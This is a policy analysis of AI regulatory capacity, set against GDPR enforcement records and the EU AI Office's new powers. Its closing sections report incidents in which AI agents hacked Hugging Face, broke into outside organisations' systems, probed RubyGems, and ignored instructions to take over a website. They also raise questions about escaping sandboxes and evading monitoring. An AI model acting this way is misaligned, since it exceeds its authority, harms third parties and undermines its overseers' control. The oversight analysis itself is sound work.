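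Rwanda's cabinet approved the new agency on 8 June 2026. Paula Ingabire, the minister responsible, said in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* that "readiness is not the same as delivery", and that no existing institution had a single mandate to drive AI across the country. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials on 27 October, to posts covering operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships. The agency's remit includes ethics and safety, but most of it concerns getting AI built and used. Neither the agency nor the earlier office had regulation as its main job, so it would be wrong to call the agency a failed regulator.

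Indonesia's 2020 strategy, which runs to 2045, called for an AI Ethics Council. Chowdhury and Das write that the council still does not exist. The confusion over Rwanda's office is a reason to be careful with such claims, although an ethics council would be harder to overlook than a small office in a ministry. Chowdhury and Das also report that Indonesia's National Data Centre suffered a major breach in 2024, while the country was introducing facial recognition for the police without any legal framework. Ghana's cabinet approved the country's AI strategy only in February 2026, more than two years after its launch, and the Responsible AI Office promised in the strategy still did not exist two months later.

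### What the AGILE Index measures

According to Chowdhury and Das, the AGILE Index 2025 shows middle-income countries trailing richer ones by over 40 percentage points in their ability to put regulation into practice. The index, led by two Beijing institutes, scores 40 countries on 43 indicators and ranks China first. Zeng and colleagues sort the indicators into four pillars, and the average gap between the two groups of countries is well below 40 points in each.

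| Pillar | High-income average | Middle-income average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 | −1 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 | 20 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 | −3 |

Richer countries have more instruments, such as AI laws and seats in international bodies, but they do no better on effectiveness. The index's findings on effectiveness cover matters such as public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, open models and the number of academic papers on governance. None concerns inspections or fines, so they don't show whether richer countries enforce their rules better. Formal adoption raises a country's score quite directly. The United States dropped from first place to second mainly because of its looser approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of an executive order on AI safety.

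A newer index, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), covers 135 countries and also looks for evidence that governments have carried out their frameworks. The index acknowledges that a country engaged in serious misuse of AI may still score relatively well on other parts of it. These scores cannot establish whether poorer countries enforce AI rules less than rich ones, though that is plausible.

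### South Korea's postponed penalties

Even a country with plenty of capacity can adopt AI institutions without enforcing their rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, making the country the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law (Yoo, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists new bodies of familiar kinds, including a national committee under the president, a policy centre and a safety research institute.

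South Korea's science ministry is running a grace period of at least a year. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry will generally postpone both investigations and fines during this time, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. Postponing investigations also means the ministry will learn less about who is breaking the rules.

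The fines will be small when they come. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, gives the maximum as 30 million won, about US$22,500. Foreign AI companies with yearly revenue of at least one trillion won and no office in South Korea can be fined, for example, for not appointing a representative there. Appointing one could easily cost them more than the fine, which is at most 0.003% of their revenue, a thousandth of the 3% that the EU can impose.

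Writing about the draft decree of September 2025, Min, a privacy lawyer, called the regulatory functions of South Korea's AI law "largely symbolic". He quoted ministry documents that described the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", and noted that the government had added the word "strategy" to the name of the national AI committee. The EU also planned a delay before it could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, but that delay had an end date, while South Korea has set only a minimum length for its own. If the ministry begins investigating in 2027, Min will have been too harsh. It should be able to, since by his own account the country already has a strong enforcement agency for privacy law.

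### Whether capacity follows

Defenders of copying can say that a paper institution is easy to set up and gives reformers something to build on. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, accepts that this sometimes happens. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, he points out that decades of non-binding data protection frameworks shaped the GDPR. He calls non-binding norms "iterative" when they move towards binding law and "substitutive" when they take the place of enforcement.

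He worries that international AI governance now consists mostly of the substitutive kind. Between 2023 and 2026, governments issued non-binding declarations at summits in Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. He compares the result to inflation, in which money printed without a matching rise in output buys less. The more declarations governments issue without the capacity to enforce them, the less each one influences behaviour. Companies see that nothing follows a declaration, so they sign the next one and carry on as before. People who don't follow the subject closely may assume that somebody is in charge, and the pressure for binding rules falls. Westphal and Zajac similarly found that companies that adopted a pay plan without using it became less likely to reform further.

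Floridi suggests four signs that a text is meant to lead to further action: it has a review date or mechanism, it is presented as preparation for a binding instrument with a timetable, it assigns tasks to identifiable bodies, and it requires some monitoring or reporting. He finds none of them in the New Delhi declaration. Rwanda's policy has more of them, since it names a lead institution, sets financial years for its activities and makes an office responsible for monitoring, but it does not commit the government to a binding law. Even a text with all four signs may fail if politicians lose interest.

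One objection to Floridi is that he may be judging too early, since nuclear governance took decades to produce binding treaties. He replies that AI changes much faster, and that the states and companies best able to bring order have the least reason to want it. Bletchley is an awkward example for him because, although the declaration bound nobody, Britain founded its institute after the same summit and other governments followed. He also discloses that he led one of the initiatives he credits with influencing the AI Act, so his choice of examples is not entirely disinterested.

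The argument for copying first is strongest where what is borrowed works with few staff, as a testing method can, or where the state already has capable regulators, as South Korea does. It is much weaker in Bangladesh, where seven new bodies would compete for the same few specialists. Chowdhury and Das recommend that developing countries act now, but start with one well-funded regulator, trained civil servants and two or three sectors. Moses Mugisha argues in *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (allAfrica, 2026) that Rwanda deliberately chose a similar order, devoting about 70% of its policy's content to skills so that officials would understand AI before they wrote rules for it. This order makes sense if some of the trained people end up in oversight, but for now Rwanda's new institutions will mostly employ them to spread the use of AI.

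## Staff, money and procedure: the record of Europe's data protection authorities

The GDPR, Floridi's example of non-binding norms that grew into binding law, has applied since 25 May 2018. The data protection authorities (DPAs) that enforce it have had more than eight years to hire staff, investigate companies, impose fines and defend those fines in court. No AI regulator has a comparable record, and AI regulators deal with several of the same companies as the DPAs.

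### How a case reaches a decision

On paper, DPAs are well equipped to enforce the law. They can investigate after a complaint or on their own initiative, order a company to change how it handles personal data, and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Article 52 of the GDPR protects their independence and requires each member state to give its authority enough staff, money and technical resources. Article 57 requires them to handle every complaint within a reasonable time, a duty that has proved expensive.

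When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its European headquarters takes charge. The GDPR calls this the lead supervisory authority. The national authorities also sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026), its annual report for 2025, describes the route a case takes:

1. Somebody complains to an authority, or the lead authority opens a case itself.
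2. The lead authority investigates and shares relevant information with the other authorities concerned.
3. It writes a draft decision and sends it to them for comment.
4. If nobody objects, the lead authority adopts the decision. If others raise reasoned objections, it can revise the draft.
5. If it rejects the objections, the board settles the dispute with a binding decision, and the lead authority has to base its final decision on that.

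The other authorities can object to a draft, but they cannot write one, so a case cannot move forward until the lead authority has finished investigating. An authority that cannot wait may take urgent measures, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. It needs the board's backing to make them final.

Many of the biggest cases are pending before Ireland's Data Protection Commission. It is the lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, according to Ryan (2023) in *5 years*, a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group. Luxembourg leads for Amazon, and the Netherlands for Netflix and Uber. Ireland attracted many of these companies with low taxes and now depends on them. Three companies, presumably Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly, reportedly pay almost half of the country's corporation tax, according to Rudl (2026)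 in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*. An Irish government therefore has an obvious reason to want a lenient regulator, but this does not show that the regulator is lenient.

### Staff and budgets from 2020 to 2026

*Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (2020) gives an early count of the authorities' technical staff. Its publisher, Brave, had a commercial interest in the subject because it makes a web browser that blocks advertising trackers. Brave asked 48 authorities how many people with a technical background worked on investigations or enforcement, excluding those who only ran the office's own computers. It counted 305 in the EU and Britain, 29% of them in Germany. Only six national authorities had more than ten such specialists, and seven had two or fewer. Half of the national authorities had a yearly budget of €5 million or less. Britain's authority,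 the largest, had 680 staff, of whom 3% worked on technology.

If anything, 305 is too high, since it includes vacancies and people in policy or research roles. Austria, Belgium, Cyprus and Latvia also relied on outside consultants. Most of the figures came from the authorities themselves, so Brave's commercial interest is a bigger concern for its interpretation than for the figures. Brave blamed national governments, arguing that authorities held back from using their powers against the largest technology companies because they could not afford the resulting lawsuits.

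For *GDPR in practice* (2024), researchers for the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 70 interviews with data protection authority staff across all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities, they separately interviewed the head, an official in charge of international cooperation, and an official in charge of complaints, investigations or sanctions.

An overwhelming majority of interviewees told FRA that their workload had risen significantly with the GDPR. Governments had raised budgets when the law took effect, but complaints kept growing, and some were petty or repetitive. Because the law requires authorities to answer every complaint, many put complaints ahead of their other tasks. Some interviewees said their authority lacked the resources to open any investigations on its own initiative. Relying on complaints affects which violations an authority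 finds, because people complain about what they can see, such as an unwanted email, and rarely about data that a company quietly combines and sells.

Authorities also had difficulty hiring. They compete with private employers for lawyers and computer specialists, and in some countries they must recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to produce generalists who need training on the job. Interviewees also said that in many member states a company under investigation has no duty to cooperate. Officials rarely describe their own authority as overfunded, so the interviews are weak evidence of how large the shortage is, but better evidence of what authorities drop when they run short.

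Newer figures from Ireland suggest that the pressure has not eased. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than the year before. It concluded 11,734, up 12%, and so fell behind by about 4,400 cases. Des Hogan, its chairperson, said that many complainants had used AI, which made the paperwork longer and more complicated. The authority had 295 staff at the end of 2025, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* (2026). In 2020 it had about 140, judging by Brave's statement that the authority's 21 technology specialists made up 15% of its staff.

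The board remains small. In 2025 its secretariat organised more than 500 meetings with 47 staff, including support staff, and the board's budget was €8.8 million. Isabelle Vereecken, the secretariat's head, said in the EDPB report that staffing no longer matched its needs, and that she would advise her 2018 self to ask for more people from the start. The board obtained more posts for 2026. It also pays outside experts to build tools that any authority can use, including software for auditing websites, and in October 2025 it trained 50 people from 24 countries in AI and AI auditing. In 2020 Brave had asked for something much more ambitious, a permanent EU unit of technical investigators.

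Data protection authorities across Europe imposed about €1.15 billion in fines in 2025. The board's text gives €1,145,760,374, while its table of countries adds up to about €15 million more. Ireland and France imposed roughly 88% of the table's total, Ireland with four fines and France with 84. Slovakia imposed 542 fines, the most of any country, averaging €865 each.

### Whether money was the problem

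Johnny Ryan co-wrote the Brave report that blamed governments for underfunding the authorities. By 2021 he had moved to ICCL, whose *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) still listed underfunding and a lack of specialists among the problems, alongside Ireland's failure to produce draft decisions. ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023), written by Ryan, changed that diagnosis and said a lack of money did not appear to be the main problem.

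The authorities' combined budget had doubled since 2016 to €337.6 million. Ireland's, at about €23 million, was the fifth largest in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Yet Ireland had completed only eight large cross-border investigations since 2018. The European Data Protection Board had voted to overrule 67% of Ireland's decisions in such cases and demanded tougher sanctions.

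That percentage is based on very few cases. ICCL first published 75%, then corrected it after the board reclassified one decision, a change consistent with six decisions out of eight becoming six out of nine. The contrast with other countries is more informative. By Ryan's count, the board had overruled only one other authority, once.

A staff shortage can explain why an authority takes years to write a draft, but it explains much less well why other regulators find the draft too mild. Their objections are ICCL's best evidence that money was not the whole problem. The Irish officials may have been unwilling to go further, or they may have read the law more narrowly than their colleagues or wanted decisions that would survive an appeal. The Irish authority did sue the board over parts of three binding decisions from 2022, disputing the board's competence to impose them, and the EU's General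 Court dismissed the case in January 2025.

The Irish authority had already rejected ICCL's 2021 statistics as "inaccurate". Graham Doyle, its deputy commissioner, told ITPro that the authority had received more than 1,200 cross-border complaints from other authorities and resolved over 600 of them (ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*). Both sides could be right, because ICCL counted final decisions after an investigation, whereas Doyle counted complaints that the authority had closed. According to Ryan, the authority settled 83% of the cross-border complaints it concluded by "amicable resolution", in which the company and the complainant reach an agreement. This is a good result for somebody who wants an old account deleted, but it does nothing for the millions of other users if the company's general practice is unlawful.

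The Irish authority's budget ranks fifth in Europe, but it may still be small for a body that supervises most of the world's largest technology companies. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) reports that the authority, when requesting the money, compared its resources with the European Commission's. The Commission had 270 people and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone, the EU's law on online platforms, while the authority had 280 staff and €29.4 million for all its work. In the same correspondence, the authority complained of an "(unfair) narrative of recent years".

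Later fines weaken the charge of unwillingness, though less than their size suggests. Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) notes that the board had instructed it to impose a fine. The €530 million fine on TikTok in April 2025, over transfers of data to China, is better evidence of willingness, because the board adopted no binding decisions that year and so did not force the fine on the Irish authority by majority vote. The board takes the absence of disputes as a sign of growing consensus. It could also mean that the other authorities had become less inclined to object, but the size of the TikTok fine makes that less likely in this case.

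Several changes in Ireland came at roughly the same time. The government announced in 2022 that it would add two commissioners to the existing one (The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023)), and the third took office in October 2025. Helen Dixon, who had led the authority since before the GDPR, left. Staff numbers grew, and binding decisions had shown officials what their colleagues expected. One country's record is not enough to separate the effects of money, leadership and experience. The most defensible reading is that a shortage of staff made Irish cases slow, while caution or a narrower view of the law made the early drafts mild.

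The table of fines shows that Slovakia's authority issued 542 fines in 2025, although its 2022 budget of about €1.7 million was among the smaller ones in Europe. Authorities with little money can punish many small violators, but they cannot easily afford a technical investigation of a large company and the years of litigation after it.

### Eight years for one case

In 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google stored people's locations even when they had switched location history off. Norway's consumer council then documented how the design of Google's settings pushed people into constant tracking, and the European consumer organisation BEUC and seven other groups complained. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February 2020. On 21 September 2026 it announced a fine of €403 million and gave Google six months to comply with the law. The decision covers conduct between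 25 May 2018 and 4 February 2020.

Agustín Reyna, the head of BEUC, welcomed the decision but said that acting late can do as much harm as not acting at all, Rudl reports. Delay also made the fine cheaper, since at a discount rate of 10% a year, €403 million due in September 2026 was worth about €215 million when the inquiry opened. The GDPR's limit, based on Christoph's figures for Google's parent company, is more than €12 billion, about thirty times the fine.

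In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation meant to shorten such cases. From April 2027 a lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. The Google inquiry took 79 months from opening to final decision. The regulation also sets common rules for accepting complaints and lets authorities close simple ones early. The EDPB spent part of 2025 planning how to apply the regulation.

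The deadlines address the point at which cases have stalled, but the regulation provides no additional investigators. The Irish authority warned its government that this regulation, together with new laws on AI and political advertising, would greatly increase its workload. An authority that must finish cases in 15 months with the same staff can work faster, drop other work or investigate less deeply. Shallower investigations would produce decisions that are on time but easier to overturn.

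### Four billion euros imposed, twenty million collected

Irish law adds a further obstacle after the decision. A fine does not become payable until a court confirms it. If the company does not appeal, the authority must still ask the Circuit Court for confirmation, and if the company appeals within 28 days, the authority cannot collect anything until the appeal ends. Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, the authority's own list, gives the position of every fine as of 20 April 2026. Grouped by type of organisation, the entries look like this:

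| Fines imposed by the Irish authority | Entries | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies, collected | 2 | €17.45 million |
| Other organisations, collected | 19 | €2.63 million |
| Technology companies, under appeal | 11 | €4,017.5 million |
| Other organisations, not yet collected | 3 | €0.68 million |

The authority had collected about 0.5% of the €4.04 billion it had imposed in fines. Meta had paid one fine of €17 million and Twitter one of €450,000. Of the other 19 collected fines, 11 fell on public bodies, including universities, councils and the health service. Most of the rest fell on financial or health-care firms, including a credit union fined €5,000. The technology companies appealed against 13 of 15 decisions, by The Irish Times' count, which treats two entries in the list as two decisions each. Even a €5.5 million fine on WhatsApp went to court. After the Google decision,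 the total imposed rose to about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million had been paid (The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026)).

A company in this position has good reason to appeal. At a 10% discount rate, postponing a €1.2 billion fine by one year is worth about €109 million, unless a court later adds interest, and that would cover a large legal bill. The company may also win. A small organisation gains little from postponing a €40,000 fine and cannot spread its legal costs over billions in revenue.

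Appeals move slowly because the parties can dispute who may sue before a court considers the fine. WhatsApp was fined €225 million in August 2021, after a binding decision by the board. It challenged the board's decision in the EU's General Court, which held that WhatsApp had no right to do so. In February 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that it did. The board was a party to 15 cases before the EU courts in 2025, most of them attempts to annul its binding decisions.

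Going to court can also increase a fine. In Denmark, where courts set the amount, a district court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300, based on ILVA's own turnover. The High Court asked the Court of Justice how to calculate the fine, then used the turnover of the whole corporate group and raised it to about €200,700, according to the EDPB. The Danish authority had originally proposed a fine at that level. The case ran from 2018 to 2025, but the precedent it gave authorities elsewhere matters far more than the fine itself.

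An unpaid fine still has some effect, since the company has to defend itself and the authority may have issued an order with the fine. ICCL calls orders that compel a company to change its practices the strongest tool in the GDPR. Counting only the money paid would therefore understate enforcement, and it would not show whether companies had changed their conduct.

### What companies did about it

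Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues (2020) tested websites' conduct directly in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*. They collected the designs of 680 consent pop-ups, supplied by the five leading providers, from the 10,000 most popular websites in Britain. Only 11.8% met all three of the study's conditions: consent was an explicit act, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no optional boxes were ticked in advance. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

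Almost all of these websites had visibly responded to the law by adding a pop-up, but most of the pop-ups did not give people the choice that the law requires. This makes the result a clear measure of symbolic compliance. It is limited, however, because it comes from the GDPR's first two years, before most of the large fines, and covers only what visitors see. A site with a perfect pop-up could still ignore the visitor's answer. Because a handful of suppliers designed the pop-ups, a regulator who persuaded five companies to change their templates could have improved hundreds of sites at once.

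Later official evidence is less precise. MLex's *Failure to meet GDPR basics in Ireland is widespread, DPC report says* (2026) summarises the Irish authority's report for 2025, which describes failure to meet basic duties as a recurring concern, but complaints and breaches are a poor basis for estimating how common such failures are. FRA's interviewees noticed that companies carried out few of the risk assessments that the law requires before hazardous uses of data, and suspected that many did not understand their duties. In 2025 the board coordinated a check by 32 authorities on how organisations handle requests to erase data, and 764 organisations responded. Such checks are cheap, and if the authorities repeated the same one every few years, they would learn whether conduct was improving.

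### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's authority, the Garante, acted against a major AI company unusually early. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and on 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante issued an emergency ban within days. It decided on a €15 million fine on 2 November 2024 and announced it that December. It found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not properly informed people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign.

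The Court of Rome suspended Italy's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court's reasons, published on 28 May, were that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI; it did not find the company innocent (PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026)). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, had concluded that the court overturned the substance of the decision. The annulment cancelled both the fine and the information campaign, as reported in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) by Wilson Sonsini, OpenAI's lawyers.

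PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) describes the ruling as resting almost entirely on one procedural point. Any national authority can investigate a company that has no establishment in the EU, but once the company has one, the lead authority in that country takes over. OpenAI had none when the Garante began its investigation and set one up in Ireland while the investigation was still running. If such a move can take a case away from the authority that built it, a company under investigation has a reason to set up in the country whose regulator it prefers.

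The Italian case is odd when set against the steps from rule to changed conduct. The Garante had a rule and specialists, detected a violation, reached a decision and imposed a sanction, and it was quick by European standards. The case failed over whether the Garante had the legal power to act, which a regulator would normally settle first. More money would not have saved it, except perhaps by paying for better advice on jurisdiction.

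Both countries' authorities are still acting against AI companies. The Garante also fined Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, €158,000 (Multiplayer.it, *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*). The Irish authority opened an inquiry in 2025 into X's use of Europeans' data to train AI models (Data Protection Commission, *Annual Report 2025* (2026)) and another in February 2026 into X and its chatbot Grok. Including the Grok inquiry, it had five large investigations into X under way.

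### What carries over to AI regulators

Large AI companies will probably appeal nearly every fine, since the sums and incentives are much the same as in data protection cases. Lawmakers could reduce the harm these appeals do by requiring companies to pay first and refunding them if they win. Under Irish law, by contrast, a regulator cannot collect a fine until the courts have finished. An AI regulator would also need a litigation budget separate from its budget for investigations.

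AI regulators will probably face worse competition for technical staff than data protection authorities have. Those authorities struggled to hire people who could inspect a website or a phone app. Far fewer people can test an advanced AI model, and AI companies pay them very well. Shared tools like the board's website software help in part, but someone in each authority still has to understand the results. Some governments are also giving their data protection authority new duties under the AI Act, adding work to a body that is already behind.

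The lead-authority bottleneck does not apply to general-purpose AI models, because the Commission supervises their providers directly, wherever they are headquartered. This removes the advantage of being based in a country with a friendly regulator. It also removes a safeguard, because other national authorities could review the Irish authority's drafts and outvote it, while the AI Office has no peer authorities that can do this. If the Commission were too lenient with a company, courts, Parliament or public pressure would have to correct it.

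Data protection law covers nearly every shop, school and clinic, while the rules for general-purpose models apply to a small number of companies, so the AI Office should have fewer complaints to handle and more freedom to choose its cases. But complaints also gave data protection authorities information they did not have to gather themselves. Journalists and consumer groups discovered Google's location tracking with ordinary phones. Members of the public have no similar way to find out that a model would help someone build a weapon, or that it behaved badly in a company's internal tests, so an AI regulator has to look for these problems itself.

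Slowness is the worst fault for AI regulators to copy. When Ireland decided the Google case after eight years, the company still had billions of users and handled location data, so an order to comply could do some good. AI companies replace their leading models within months. A decision that took eight years would concern a model that nobody had used for years, and its only practical effect would be on how the company handled its next model.

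## Legal powers: the EU AI Office and the national AI authorities

The European Commission was quick to use its powers over general-purpose AI models once they took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December its AI Office had sent developers several rounds of questions and was reading the replies, but the Commission had not yet opened a formal case. The national authorities that enforce most of the rest of the AI Act have started more slowly, and the EU has postponed the largest part of the rules they will enforce.

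### What developers owe

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models, which carry what the Act calls systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's examples of such harm include loss of control, cyberattacks and biological incidents. A model falls into this group if it reaches a defined level of capability or the Commission designates it, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

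These duties are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns them into commitments that an official can check. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they meet the same duties. Christoph writes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more, and more detailed, requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, but the office has still pressed them with hard questions repeatedly since the summer.

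The office still depends heavily on what signatories tell it. In November, three non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in a letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance by checking how much computing power a company used or whether its test results are right.

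### From a request to a fine

The Act gives the Commission four powers over these developers, and its articles set them out in roughly the order the Commission would use them.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. It can do so whenever it needs the information to check compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering. The company also risks a fine if its answer is incomplete or misleading.

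Under Article 92 the office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the source code, or to the model through the interface that customers' software uses or other technical means. The office can open an evaluation if the company's answers under Article 91 were not enough to establish whether it complies, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the office, formally alerts it to a systemic risk. An alert allows the office to evaluate a company even if its paperwork looks complete.

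Before August the office could only ask for access to models, and it struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told a member of Parliament that access would become mandatory where necessary, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July, Virkkunen announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity, by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*). The European Commission has also been consulting experts on how qualified and independent the outside evaluators that developers use under the code should be. The office now has a right of access, but in the first months it may not have enough people or equipment to use it fully.

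Article 93 lets the Commission order a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or in the extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given serious and substantiated grounds for concern, so a shortage of evaluators weakens this power too.

A company can avoid an order by offering commitments during what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make the commitments legally binding and declare that it sees no need for further action. EU competition law has a similar procedure. Unlike the amicable settlements in Irish data protection cases, a binding commitment could change how a company treats all its users, and it would be much faster than litigation. But officials with few staff might accept a vague promise because it ends the case. Christoph expects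 other developers to read the first commitments closely to judge how much conflict the office is willing to face.

Under Article 101, a company that refuses information, denies access to a model or disobeys an order faces the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €15 million, as one that breaks the underlying rules. This is sensible, because if the maximum fine for withholding information were much lower, a company with something serious to hide would do better to say nothing. It could still do better that way if the Commission in practice imposed only light fines for withholding information.

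The 3% ceiling is lower than the 6% in the Digital Services Act, but the €15 million figure allows fines above 3% of turnover for developers with a turnover under €500 million.

For a large developer, losing the European market could be worse than a fine. If a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, two months without European sales would cost it 3.3% of its annual revenue (0.2 × 2/12), more than the largest fine. European businesses that had built products on the model would also suffer, so the Commission has good reason to hesitate before using this power.

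The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission will conduct certain proceedings under the Act. It dates from 20 July, 13 days before the powers took effect on 2 August. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), enforcement of the Act's outright bans, such as the ban on systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, also began on 2 August.

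### Four months of questions

The requests sent on 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", a title Mätzler considers misleading. The office expected companies to have already worked out whether the rules covered them, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

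Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office's questions to developers of the most advanced models dealt with how they protect a model from theft by people or by an AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies.

The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal enquiries. Choosing targets this way took little effort, because anyone can see that a public document is missing, whereas checking whether a published summary is accurate would require access to the training data.

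The AI Office then asked about the Hugging Face hack and a second incident, in which an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. In a speech on 9 October, Virkkunen said the office was asking, among other things, whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

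In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That risk had not yet caused a known incident, so the office was looking beyond publicized incidents.

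By 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The EU had therefore not yet opened a formal case when Euronews wrote in October that it was investigating the two companies.

The office came close to formal proceedings fifteen weeks after its first request, which is fast compared with the data protection cases, though a request for information is also the easiest of the four powers to use. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit group that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". On that estimate, the office has until early February. The November letter still called for evaluations, market restrictions and fines, which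 suggests that its writers knew of none.

The first formal case may depend on whether the Act applies at all. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts the incidents, because they happened during tests. If a court agreed, the Commission would lose over its legal power rather than the facts, much as Italy's data protection authority did against OpenAI.

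The exemption may fit some models better than others. One of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, the company's flagship, which developers were already ranking against its rivals that month, according to The Next Web. A developer whose unreleased model escaped from a laboratory would have a stronger case than OpenAI, which would have to argue that a model on sale was still only a research project. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) similarly conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require companies to report future ones. That would be odd, since companies test their most capable models before releasing them.

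### Incidents the office did not hear about

Two days before the enforcement powers took effect, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before the incidents became public (Foo, 2026, for Reuters). Benifei's complaint about learning of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog therefore does not apply to the Commission.

Two other incidents support the complaint better. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm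 the claim about security flaws.

Also in May, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored their instructions, took over a German-language website and used it as an improvised discussion forum. The Brussels Times reported in *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the website incident. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, which would reconcile the two accounts, but his quoted words do not make this clear.

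The Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be before a developer must report it. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly, since it reported only the worst of the known cases. A company that believed its agents had only fetched public files would have had no reason to report the RubyGems incident, but a company hiding an attack could give the same explanation. A published list of examples would make it harder for a company that did not report an incident to claim that it had misunderstood the duty, whereas more inspectors would not fix this problem.

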